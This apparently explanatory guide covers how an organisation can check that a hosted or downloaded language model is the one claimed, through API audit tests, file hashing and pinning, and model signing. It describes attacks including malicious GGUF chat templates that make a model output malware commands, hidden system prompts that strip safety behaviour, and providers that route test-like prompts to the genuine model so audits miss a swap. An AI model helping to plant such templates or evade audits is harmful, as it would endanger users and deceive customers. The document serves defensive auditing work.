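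The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked (adjusted so that software can later recognise their text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. Hosts usually return text rather than tokens, so a real audit has to compare characters, which also lowers the power.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave different answers from Meta's published weights at both precisions, and each set of test prompts cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. The researchers published their code so that others could repeat the audit.

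A large distance does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. The clinic could therefore receive an alarm even when its doctors find the letters just as good.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Sending each prompt ten times makes a test easier for a provider to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one API request per prompt, but the tester must be able to run the genuine model locally, which limits the test to open-weight models. The clinic could use it on its notes model if it rented that model from a host, but not on a closed letter model.

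For each of 100 prompts, the tester gets one answer from the API and generates 100 answers locally. The genuine model then scores all 101. At each position, it orders every possible token from most to least probable, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' places in these orderings. An answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. If 37 of the 100 local answers score lower than the API's answer, the API answer's rank is 0.37. Over the 100 prompts, ranks from an endpoint serving the genuine model should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how far they depart from an even spread.

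Zhu and colleagues also simulated a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute. They varied the share from none to all and averaged the test's power across these shares. Average power was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits. For 8-bit versions it was 0.13 or less, and model equality testing did about as badly. Hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's safety behaviour were much easier to detect, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90. The test also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) within the first pass over 500 examples.

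Moving the same model to a different type of graphics chip raised an alarm in 6% to 9% of trials, against an expected 5%. For model equality testing, the rate was 8% to 14%. Ordinary hardware differences can therefore push the false alarm rate above the expected level.

Model equality testing flagged Hugging Face's hosted Mistral model in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. They disagreed because the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the equality test's comparison. When the researchers restored the space, the equality test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

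### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that needs neither the weights nor long answers. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two first tokens are tied as the most probable. A lower temperature *T* makes such a prompt more sensitive to changes in the model, because the software gives each token a probability proportional to exp(score/*T*). Suppose a small update to the weights raises one of the tied scores by 0.005. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities move from 50/50 to about 50.1/49.9, which no affordable test could detect. At 0.001, they move to 99.3/0.7.

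Exact ties should almost never occur, but the researchers found them on most commercial endpoints, probably because of rounding and variation between runs. To set up the test, they sent random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and kept those that produced more than one first token. They sampled five of these prompts 50 times each as a baseline. Each later check samples each of the five prompts three times, for a total of 15 requests.

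Even when nothing has changed, a prompt with a 50/50 tie between two tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the method averages over several prompts. With five prompts, all of them would do this only about once in 1,000 checks.

B3IT reached an ROC AUC of 0.9 on a benchmark of slightly altered small open-weight models. ROC AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. Hourly B3IT checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT reached 0.87 even when the only change was a single step of fine-tuning.

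Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then differed from it for at least four more. This rule filters out most chance alarms but delays detection by four days. They found changes at eight endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection on 29 January from Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

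The clinic would face two obstacles in using B3IT. The method sets the temperature to its minimum, but Anthropic's API version of October 2026 no longer has a temperature setting. It also needs to see the first token the model produces, which was impossible on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. In a wider survey, about 78% of 131 endpoints had at least one usable border input. Because B3IT is sensitive, where it works it is better for triggering further tests than for reaching a conclusion. The clinic could run it every hour and send its 430 task prompts only after a lasting alarm.

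### API-TAIL and honest differences in serving

Two honest hosts can serve the same open-weight model differently. One may use a lower default temperature, while the other may penalise repeated words or add a system prompt. A test that compares both with a single reference may wrongly flag either as a substitution. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) therefore used a broader null hypothesis (the assumption a test tries to reject), which is that the endpoint serves the claimed model under some legitimate configuration. They built 16 to 19 such configurations for each setting, including quantized weights.

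The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts once each and, as in the rank-based test, scores the answers with a local copy of the claimed model. An answer's score is how many standard deviations more surprising its tokens are than expected under that model. The tester then finds the single temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. This corrects for differences that affect all answers, such as a host's lower temperature. Individual answers from another model should still stand out, so the tester counts the answers that score above 3.

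The alarm threshold comes from simulated audits of every legitimate configuration. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was seven unusual answers, so the eighth raised an alarm. If a host sends 10% of requests to a substitute, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and an alarm requires eight of those to be unusual for the genuine model.

The detection rate depends on the substitute. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer, was caught in every simulated audit at this rate. Qwen's own previous release, served by a third party, was caught in 33% of audits, or 62% with 400 requests. When the same release came from the developer's platform and wrote long answers, the method almost never detected it, even when it answered 25% of requests. On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. A test of 200 requests cost under $0.16 and took two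 to eight minutes of GPU time.

Mei and colleagues gave model equality testing and the rank-based test the same broad null hypothesis, and neither detected any 10% mixture in their main comparison. To avoid flagging honest hosts, both tests needed thresholds too high to detect a small share of answers from another model. The choice of configurations matters as much for API-TAIL, which flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits when its pool omitted repetition and presence penalties.

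Whether a host is honest if it serves a model at a different precision depends partly on what the customer wants. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by questions at the edge of their knowledge, flagged none of nine hosts that ran two models at various precisions. A rival method, IRIS, flagged one of them. *KBF* counts this as a false alarm, but a customer paying for a particular precision might want the warning.

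| | Model equality testing | Rank-based test | B3IT | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Weights or earlier answers | Weights | Earlier answers | Weights |
| API requests per test | About 250 | 100 | 15 | 200 |
| Quantization | Good power, but weak for 16-bit | 4-bit partly, 8-bit hardly ever | Outside its benchmark | Mostly accepted as honest |
| Fine-tuning | Over 50% power after 42 steps | Within one pass over 500 examples | ROC AUC 0.87 after one step | Not tested |
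| Full substitution | 100% power, or about 75% between similar Llama models | Stronger than model equality testing | Found a swap the host had announced | Tested up to 25% of requests |
| 10% mixture | None with the broad null hypothesis | None with the broad null hypothesis | Outside its benchmark | 33% to 100% for the main substitutes |

### Providers that recognise or forbid tests

A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model could avoid detection by sending anything that looks like a test to the genuine one. Random one-token prompts that arrive every hour from the same account are easy to spot. The rank-based test and API-TAIL are harder to evade because they use ordinary prompts once each. However, Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could use the genuine model for any prompt on which the substitute would stand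 out. The clinic can make its test less conspicuous by sending realistic letters at irregular times, from the same account and with the same settings as its normal traffic.

This matters more with unofficial resellers than with a large developer that sells its own model. The developer has a reputation to lose, and the faults in Anthropic's postmortem were accidents. Zhang and colleagues compared answers from 24 reseller endpoints with the known response patterns of many models, and 11 endpoints failed. Fifteen of the 17 resellers they identified were run by individuals who did not disclose their identities. Passing a test would be weak evidence of how such a service will handle the next request.

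Contract terms can also restrict benchmarking, so the clinic should get written permission before it automates a test and certainly before it publishes a comparison. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking in the public interest.

### Alarms without a known cause

Even a reliable alarm leaves open what has changed. A 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, describes four small probes of deployed systems:

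- One looked at answers that steer a risky request somewhere safer without refusing it, which a count of refusals would miss.
- One compared different endpoints for DeepSeek V3 and found that their behaviour varied.
- One found differences between languages within a single deployment.
- One repeated deterministic tests for 30 days and found that behaviour varied over time.

None of the probes can show what caused the variation. Two DeepSeek V3 endpoints may differ because of quantization, a hidden system prompt, a filter or a different release. A difference between languages may have been in the weights from the start, so it is not evidence of an update. Variation over 30 days could come from a new model or a change in the serving software. The researchers also reviewed the public documentation of 13 developers and hosts and, like Abraham and Bucknall, found none that fully tied a published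 safety evaluation to the system being served.

The Gemini experiment had the same limit, though the difference it measured was much larger. In the first run, the experimenter also sent the 100 harmful requests to Google's own API. The median rate of harmful compliance across eleven AI graders was 57% through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. Turning off Google's documented safety filters made almost no difference. The experimenter then pinned requests to two routes within OpenRouter that reported the same dated version, and the routes still behaved differently. The cause could have been different weights, a hidden system prompt or some other setting, and the experimenter could not tell which without an attestation from the serving hardware. The experiment covered one model and one intermediary, so it shows that such a gap can occur but not how common it is.

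After a lasting alarm, an engineer should first rule out changes on the clinic's own side, such as an edited system prompt or a new API version, and then check the logged model versions and the provider's changelog. Changelog quality varies widely on the Silent Updates Scorecard. The clinic can use the 430 task prompts to check whether its letters have become worse. If they have, it can respond before it knows the cause, either by having staff write letters by hand again or by switching to another model it has already tested. Meanwhile, it can send the provider the failed examples with their times and request settings.

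## Fixing and hashing the files of a downloaded model

The clinic can only test the letter model's answers, but it has every file of its notes model, so it can check whether that model has changed by comparing bytes, without sending test prompts. To do this, it needs a trustworthy record of the correct bytes, and it must compare them before any software opens the files.

### Choosing a repository and a revision

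A search by model name also turns up copies and impostors. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German security guide, therefore recommends starting at the maker's own website or documentation and following its link to the repository. If the maker publishes a quantized version, the clinic should use it. If only volunteers do, the engineer should find out who runs the account, how long it has been active and how its owner produced the files. The clinic could also download the maker's full-precision weights and quantize them itself. It would then not rely on a volunteer, but it would have to record two sets of files and the version of the conversion software.

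The engineer next opens the repository's history, copies the commit hash of the chosen revision and puts it in the download command in place of `main`. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system. Git calculates a commit hash from the names and contents of all the files and from the hash of the previous commit, so the hash covers the small text files as well as the weights. The download command needs all 40 characters of the hash, but web pages often show only the first seven.

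The commit hash is not enough by itself. Git normally calculates it with SHA-1, and researchers have constructed different files with the same SHA-1 digest. The hash also identifies a revision on Hugging Face's servers, and no software recalculates it when the clinic's server later loads a copy from its own disk. To check that copy, the clinic needs a manifest with the SHA-256 digest of every file.

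### One download and one manifest

The engineer downloads the revision once, to an internal store that the notes server can read but only a few people can change. Every later installation copies from there. If the notes server fetched the model from Hugging Face at each start, the clinic would lose its notes model if the owner deleted the repository or Hugging Face disabled it.

Nobody has loaded the model yet. A standard program such as `sha256sum` reads each file as plain bytes and prints its digest, and the engineer collects the results in the manifest. This one has invented values and shows only the first 16 characters of each digest:

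```
model:     notes-model
source:    example-lab/notes-20b
revision:  7c1e09b4d2f85a6630be91c47fd2a8e5139b60fc

size in bytes   SHA-256            file
20014336512     a91f04c7e2b85d20   model.safetensors
1184            0d6e72fb9c14a835   config.json
212             f3285ab1704ec69d   generation_config.json
9085657         62c9d80e1fb7345a   tokenizer.json
4310            b7410e9a5d83f26c   tokenizer_config.json
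3872            3c58a2f6e09b71d4   chat_template.jinja
```

The manifest is a file, so it has a digest too. The clinic writes that digest into the notes server's start-up settings, and the server accepts only a model whose manifest matches it. This one digest fixes all six files, because a change to any of them would change that file's digest, and updating the manifest with the new digest would change the manifest's own digest, which would no longer match the settings.

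*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) also recommends pinning the manifest and warns against hashing all the files joined end to end. That hash would depend on the order of the files and would not reflect where one file ends and the next begins. For example, files containing `ab` and `c` would give the same hash as files containing `a` and `bc`.

People who can write to the store should not be able to edit the start-up settings. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, tested a setup without that separation, using a small Python library that saves a manifest next to each model. When Dhekne replaced both the model and its manifest, the library accepted them because they matched. A digest kept elsewhere or a signature over the manifest would have exposed the replacement.

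### When one file differs

Suppose the notes server restarts in March and the check reports this:

| File | | Size in bytes | SHA-256, first 16 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `chat_template.jinja` | In the manifest | 3,872 | `3c58a2f6e09b71d4` |
| `chat_template.jinja` | On the server | 4,019 | `e07b95d13a6cf842` |

The other five files match, but the server should still refuse to start the model. Before restoring the file, the engineer should find out how it changed. The template is text, so comparing it line by line with the copy in the store will show the extra 147 bytes, which could be one sentence that goes into every prompt. A mismatch in the weights is harder to diagnose, because the digest cannot show whether a failing disk changed one bit or somebody swapped the whole model. The engineer can only replace the file and investigate who had access to it.

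The check should fail if a file in the manifest is missing from the folder or if the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list. `sha256sum` checks only the files on its list, so it wouldn't detect an extra Python file in the folder.

The check should also fail if it cannot run. Kliukovkin argues that a missing evidence file or a crashed checking program must stop the model from starting, just as a wrong digest does, because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise disable the check by deleting the evidence. Under this rule, the same attacker can stop the model from starting by damaging a file. Kliukovkin accepts that drawback, and the clinic should too, because its doctors can read the notes themselves until an engineer restores the files.

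### Files that a weights-only manifest misses

Hashing only the weights would leave the other five files in the example unchecked. Those files make up less than 0.05% of the download's bytes, but any of them can change what the model does.

Where the chat template is stored depends on the model's format. GGUF, the usual format for quantized models, packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file, so a digest of that file covers all three. Safetensors, another common format, holds only the weights. The template for a safetensors model is usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja` (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so a manifest that lists only the `.safetensors` files would miss the template.

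An engineer should also read the template before recording its digest. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* points out that anyone who reads a template can find added instructions, but that people do not yet treat templates as security-relevant code. In January 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 180,000 quantized models, about 88% of them in GGUF, and around 2,600 had distinct templates. The engineer should look for instructions that the template adds itself, and for conditions that search the user's message for particular words. Some legitimate templates add a standard system prompt, so added instructions are a reason to ask the publisher about them. The clinic can also override the template in the file with one it has reviewed, as ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) recommends, and should then add the reviewed template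 to the manifest.

The two configuration files that matter are `generation_config.json`, which holds default sampling settings such as the temperature, and `config.json`, which can name the custom Python code that some models need. That code may be in a different repository, and the Transformers library sets the code's version separately, with `code_revision`, which defaults to `main`. If an engineer pins the model but overlooks this setting, the weights are fixed but the code can still change. The clinic's simplest policy is to choose models that need no custom code. If it must use a model that does, it should copy the Python files into its store, have someone read them, and list them in the manifest.

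Even then, a digest covers the code in the store but not what that code downloads when it runs. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found could have replaced the password-stealing program at any time without changing a file in the repository. The notes server therefore also needs network rules that keep it from reaching the internet.

### Checking before loading

Some model file formats allow code to run when a file is loaded. The best-known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which many older model files use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call ordinary Python functions. The loader carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the rest of the file is valid.

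The digest check must read a model's files only as bytes and finish before any program loads them, because loading a pickle file can run dangerous code. The security company ReversingLabs showed this with a deliberately damaged pickle file in which Python would call a dangerous function before reaching the damage. Picklescan, a tool that searches such files for dangerous functions, stopped with an error at the damaged point and did not report the function.

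Safetensors avoids this problem because it stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. GGUF files contain no pickle instructions either, but they contain the chat template, which is a program. According to JFrog, another security company, a malicious template could run Python code as soon as `llama-cpp-python` loaded the file, until version 0.2.72 fixed this. The clinic has no reason to make an exception for formats that people consider safe, because doing so would save only a few minutes.

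### The Mir2k repositories

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five harmful models from two accounts. By the next day the five models had 2,428 downloads. Two of them, with 1,946 of those downloads, came from the account Mir2k, which offered versions of well-known models without their safety restrictions.

Each Mir2k file was a GGUF file with a Windows program added after the weights. The program could steal passwords and give an attacker control of the computer. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts that the file's header points to, so the models worked normally and loading them never started the program. The account uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary chat templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates, and the models then began every answer with a command that would start the program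 if the user ran it.

A pinned revision made a difference to only some users, as the table shows for people who downloaded the model again on 27 November, for instance because their server fetched it at every start:

| First download | Name in the download command | What the new download contained |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November | Commit hash from 25 November | Hidden program, ordinary template |
| 25 November | `main` | Hidden program, harmful template |
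| 27 November | Commit hash from 27 November | Hidden program, harmful template |
| 27 November | `main` | Hidden program, harmful template |

Pinning protected only people who had pinned before the change on 26 November, and only from the harmful template. The hidden program was in the files from the first upload, so pinning protected no one from it. People who pinned after the change fixed the harmful version in place, and its files would have passed the check at every restart against a manifest written that day. Someone who had downloaded the file on 25 November and kept it was as safe from the template as someone who had pinned before the change.

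Other parts of the procedure would have worked better. Mir2k was a new account, and 12 of its 14 repositories were empty placeholders named after models that people expected but no one had released. An engineer who had started from the maker's website would not have found the account. Anyone who read the template from 26 November onwards would have seen the added instruction. A rule to wait a week after a repository's latest change would also have helped the clinic, because Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But that was partly luck, since Düzgün happened to scan the site on the day the templates changed.

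A virus scan would have been little help. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB, and ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. A better test compares the length of a GGUF file with the length its header implies, since any bytes after the weights are surplus. Düzgün's published tool, gguf-radar, does this without running the model and can rebuild the file without the extra bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a new digest, which should go in the manifest. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which had been public for only two days, and advised readers to inspect its code and run it on an isolated machine. Data cannot be hidden this way in safetensors files, because the loader rejects any file with surplus bytes.

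After the discovery, KIberblick compared the published digest of a harmful file from the second account, timdedid, with the manifest of a model on Ollama, a separate service for downloading local models. The manifest contained the same digest, and the model was still available there on 29 November under another name, with 173 downloads. An organisation that keeps manifests for all its models can search them for such a digest within seconds, even if somebody has renamed the file.

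Five harmful repositories among 3.27 million is a very low rate, but it is a lower bound. The scan covered one site on one day and looked specifically for extra bytes and suspicious templates, so it would not have found a model whose harmful behaviour was in the weights. Nobody knows how many computers the five models infected, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person can download a file several times.

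### The gap between check and use

A check applies only to the bytes it examined, so its result is no longer reliable if someone can change the files after the check but before the software reads them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

In 2026 the security company Zafran found such a gap in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the library sent the repository two requests when it fetched a model. After the first, it checked whether the configuration referred to custom code, which it was not supposed to run without the user's consent. After the second, it loaded the model. If the repository's owner changed the configuration between the two requests, the library ran code that the check had not covered.

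Zafran measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only the first time a user downloaded a model, so the risk to any one user was tiny. However, the owner of a popular repository could briefly publish a harmful configuration and then restore the old one, and the attack would probably succeed against at least one user. Afterwards the current files would look harmless.

If both requests use the same commit hash, they refer to the same revision, so the owner cannot change the files between them. A pin does not fix the related vulnerabilities that Zafran reported. In one, a naming error made the library run a file called `None.py` if the repository contained one, even though the user had requested no custom code. A pinned revision could contain that file. In another, the library skipped the check when it loaded a model from a local folder, which is how the clinic would load it.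 The internal store therefore does not replace the search for Python files before the first digest.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws on 1 May, in Diffusers 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran published its research on 27 July and also described a similar flaw in the Transformers library. The clinic should likewise check its files as late as is practical, on the copy that the server will read. If the engineer verifies the files in the store and then copies them to the server, an error or an intruder can still change the copy. The notes server should check its own folder at every start, and the account that runs the model should be able to read the folder but not write to it.

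### Where a serving platform can check

If the clinic has a single server, it can put the check in the start-up script. Larger organisations often use Kubernetes, a system that starts programs across a group of servers and restarts them when they fail. In July 2026 Kliukovkin examined KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, to find out which component could link the version an operator named to the bytes received.

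| How the model reaches the server | What downloads it | Where a check can tie the name to the bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Container image (the package format Kubernetes uses for programs) | Kubernetes itself | Before the program starts, if the operator names the image by digest |
| Container image through KServe's own downloader (under review) | The downloader | Only in the downloader |
| Separate files from cloud storage or Hugging Face | The downloader | Only in the downloader |

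Kubernetes has an approval step, admission control, that can reject a program before it starts. If a container image is named by digest, admission control can approve that digest, and Kubernetes then delivers the matching bytes. Kliukovkin adds that when an operator attaches the model as a separate image, current checking tools need extra configuration to find the reference to it.

Separate files are more common, but admission control cannot check them because the download begins after approval. A rule at that step could look up which commit `main` refers to, but the owner could move `main` before the download starts. This is the same problem as in Diffusers, with a longer delay. Kliukovkin therefore proposed that KServe's downloader compare the digests itself and refuse to start the model if they differ. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the study appeared. It also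 includes a mode that only warns, which Kliukovkin regards as a temporary aid for organisations with many existing models, not as a security control.

The proposed check would leave a smaller gap, because the downloader would verify the files only once and then leave them in a folder shared by all the programs that start together with the model. A malicious program in that group could alter them later. If only the model server crashed and restarted, the downloader would not run again, so the server would reload the files without a new check. The design gives the model server read-only access, but the operator still has to trust the other programs in the group.

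Packaging the model as an image also makes repeated starts much faster, because Kubernetes keeps a copy on each server. In Kliukovkin's tests with a 140 GB model, a server that already had the image was ready in 11.7 seconds, compared with about 41 minutes when it had to download the files again. The first delivery took longer with the image, at about 76 minutes compared with 39 for the separate files. These times don't include loading the model onto its GPUs.

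### The time a check takes

People who skip verification often cite its cost for large models. Kliukovkin measured it on a server with eight processor cores and a fairly slow disk:

| | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Download with hashing at the same time | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Download, then hashing as a separate step | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

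Hashing during the download added no measurable time, because a processor core can calculate SHA-256 faster than the data arrived. Hashing in a separate step added 53% for the larger model, or almost 20 minutes, because the server had to read all 140 GB back from the disk. It read about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit of 125 MiB (131 MB) per second, so it spent most of that time waiting for the disk.

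With faster storage, the processor sets the pace. Dhekne measured 307 to 312 MiB per second for SHA-256 on files that were already in memory. At 307 MiB, or about 322 million bytes, per second, a 140 GB model takes:

140,000,000,000 ÷ 322,000,000 ≈ 435 seconds, or a little over 7 minutes

Hashing the clinic's 20 GB model would take about a minute at that speed and about three minutes on Kliukovkin's disk. Either is acceptable for a server that restarts a few times a year. A large model usually comes in several files, and a program can hash them on several cores at once if the disk can read them fast enough.

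GPUs can hash faster than CPUs. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that checks a model's weights once they are in GPU memory. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, and then hashes the resulting digests in pairs until one is left, a structure known as a Merkle tree. A CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash the largest model tested (8.6 GB), depending on the hash function. On the main test card, the fastest GPU version was 11 to 269 times faster across the models and functions tested. The gain for SHA-256 was smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. It reached 30 times on that card and about 52 times on an A100, a data-centre chip. Even a 30-fold gain would reduce the seven minutes for 140 GB to about 15 seconds, although a model of that size would have to be spread over several GPUs.

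Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU but only seconds on a GPU. Their main argument is that an attacker with access to GPU memory, or to the connection between the CPU and the GPU, could alter the weights after the CPU has checked them. Hashing the weights on the GPU closes that gap. An attacker with such access already has deep control of the server, so the clinic has more urgent gaps to close.

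A GPU check of this kind cannot replace the ordinary file check. Software has to open the model file before the weights can reach the GPU, and by then a malicious pickle file could already have run its code. Sentry's digest also covers only the weights, so it would have missed both the hidden program and the changed templates in the Mir2k files. A Merkle tree produces a different digest from ordinary SHA-256 hashing of the file, so the clinic would have to record both when it first approved the model.

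### Identical files in changed software

If an engineer updates the software that reads the notes model's files, its answers can change even though all six files still match the manifest. In the GGUF template flaw that JFrog described, for example, the same file was dangerous with one version of a library and harmless with the next.

Dhekne wrote Modelstamp for this situation. When a user saves a model, the library records the file's size and SHA-256 digest, along with the Python version, the platform and the versions of installed packages that matter to the model. Before loading, it checks the size and digest, then compares the recorded software with what is installed now. A wrong digest always stops normal loading. A difference in the software only produces a warning by default, but the user can make it stop loading too.

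Dhekne tested the comparison in 14 prepared cases. Ten included a change to a relevant package, such as an update of scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library, from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. Modelstamp reported the right package in all ten. In the other four, either nothing had changed or only unrelated packages had, and it reported no package changes. Modelstamp followed its own rules in these cases, but the test didn't measure how often it would warn of a change that affects a model's answers. Dhekne stresses that a different version is not proof of a problem.

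Eight further cases tested tampering. Modelstamp rejected four, including a changed model file and a manifest authenticated with the wrong key. It accepted the other four, as Dhekne had predicted. In one of these, an older model was restored with its own approved manifest, and nothing in the pair showed that it was out of date. This case matters to any organisation that keeps old versions. The clinic's start-up settings would catch it because they contain the current manifest's digest, which differs from the older one's.

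The clinic could not use Modelstamp as it stands for its notes model. The library tracks nine packages for conventional machine learning, which do not include Transformers. It also does not record graphics drivers or CUDA, the NVIDIA software that lets programs use a GPU. But the clinic can apply the same idea by adding a second list to its manifest with the versions of the serving software, its libraries, the driver and CUDA, the type of GPU, and the options in the start-up command. If the server runs the software from a container image, one entry with the image's digest covers the software and its libraries. The driver is normally installed on the host machine, so it needs its own entry.

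A difference in this second list should be handled differently from a wrong file digest, because the clinic has to update its serving software from time to time to get fixes for flaws. After a planned update, the engineer should run the notes model on a set of test notes, as for the letter model, and record the new versions if the results are good. If nobody planned the update, the notes server should stay off until the engineer knows who or what changed the software.

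## Checking who published a model, and what a valid signature leaves open

The clinic's manifest shows that the notes server is loading the files the engineer approved. It doesn't show who published them.

Many publishers print a SHA-256 digest beside the download link. Checking the file against it catches a damaged download, but an attacker who controls the page can usually replace both the file and the digest. A digest from a separate site, such as the maker's own website when the file is on Hugging Face, is better evidence because an attacker would have to change both sites.

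A publisher that signs its models generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. A signing program uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest of the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. An attacker who takes over the download page can replace the model but cannot sign the replacement with the publisher's private key.

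The attacker could still replace the model, the signature and the public key with a new matching set. The clinic therefore has to get the public key, or the signer's identity, from somewhere other than the download page and keep its own copy. It needs to do this only once per publisher, whereas it would need a new trustworthy digest for every release.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The publisher signs a manifest of all the model's files, so one signature covers the weights, tokenizer, configuration and template. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's own files.

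The project's reference software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), builds that file in layers. For the notes model from the previous section it would look roughly like this, with the digests shortened:

```
bundle (model.sig)
    verification material: certificate, log entry
    envelope
        statement
            model.safetensors      a91f04c7e2b85d20
            config.json            0d6e72fb9c14a835
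            chat_template.jinja    3c58a2f6e09b71d4
            (and the other three files)
        signature over the statement
```

The statement holds the manifest, the envelope joins the statement to its signature, and the bundle adds whatever a verifier needs to check that signature. To verify a model, the software first checks the signature over the statement, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the digests in the manifest. Without the second step, verification would show only that the publisher once signed some list of digests.

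The statement records which files the publisher signed, but not how they were made. A record of who made an artifact, from what inputs and by what process, is called provenance. The developers plan to use spare fields in the statement for information from the model's description. They are also building a separate tool that generates provenance for models trained on GitHub's or Google's cloud services.

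### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

A publisher can sign with its own key pair, which suits the clinic's internal store. The engineer who approves a model signs its manifest, and the notes server holds only the public key, so someone with write access to the store cannot replace both the model and its manifest unnoticed. The software can also use a private key held on a hardware device. A publisher with customers worldwide has a harder task, since it must guard the key for years and, if someone steals it, tell every customer to stop accepting it.

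A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person or organisation. A customer who trusts the issuing authority does not need to collect each publisher's key separately.

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, removes the long-lived private key altogether. Google recommends it as the default for models because the average developer does not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. Signing takes five steps:

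1. The publisher signs in through an identity provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which issues a short-lived token confirming the account.
2. The signing software generates a new key pair for this one model.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account for a short time.
4. The software signs the manifest.
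5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the certificate.

A customer can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, this helps a company catch a rogue insider who releases a model in its name.

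Sigstore's public log helps only if somebody checks it. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account could obtain a certificate for it and sign a malicious model. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the public log makes such a certificate detectable, but that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs. A publisher that uses Sigstore has no long-term signing key to lose, but it has to protect its account and watch the log, and the clinic cannot tell from a valid signature whether it does either. For its own internal models, the clinic is better off signing with a private key, because signing through the public service would put the engineer's email address in a public log.

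### Naming the expected signer

Anyone with a Google account can make a valid Sigstore signature, so a program that reports "signature valid" without checking for a particular signer gives the clinic almost no evidence of who published the model. The clinic must supply the identity it expects and the provider that should have confirmed that identity. The model-signing library has default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, where its developers see "no sensible defaults".

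IBM publishes a verification command for Granite, its family of open-weight models. The command runs the library's `verify sigstore` function with these settings:

| Setting | IBM's value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `--signature` | `model.sig` | The bundle to check |
| `--identity` | `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | The signer the customer expects |
| `--identity_provider` | The address of IBM's own sign-in service | The service that must have confirmed the signer |
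| `--ignore-paths` | `.git` and `.gitattributes` | Version-control files to leave out |
| Final argument | `.` (the current folder) | The model to check |

An impostor who signed a fake Granite model with a personal Google account would fail both the identity check and the provider check. Another IBM employee who signed with an ordinary company account would fail the identity check. IBM lists the expected identity and provider in its own documentation, so they do not come from the model folder, which an impostor might have filled.

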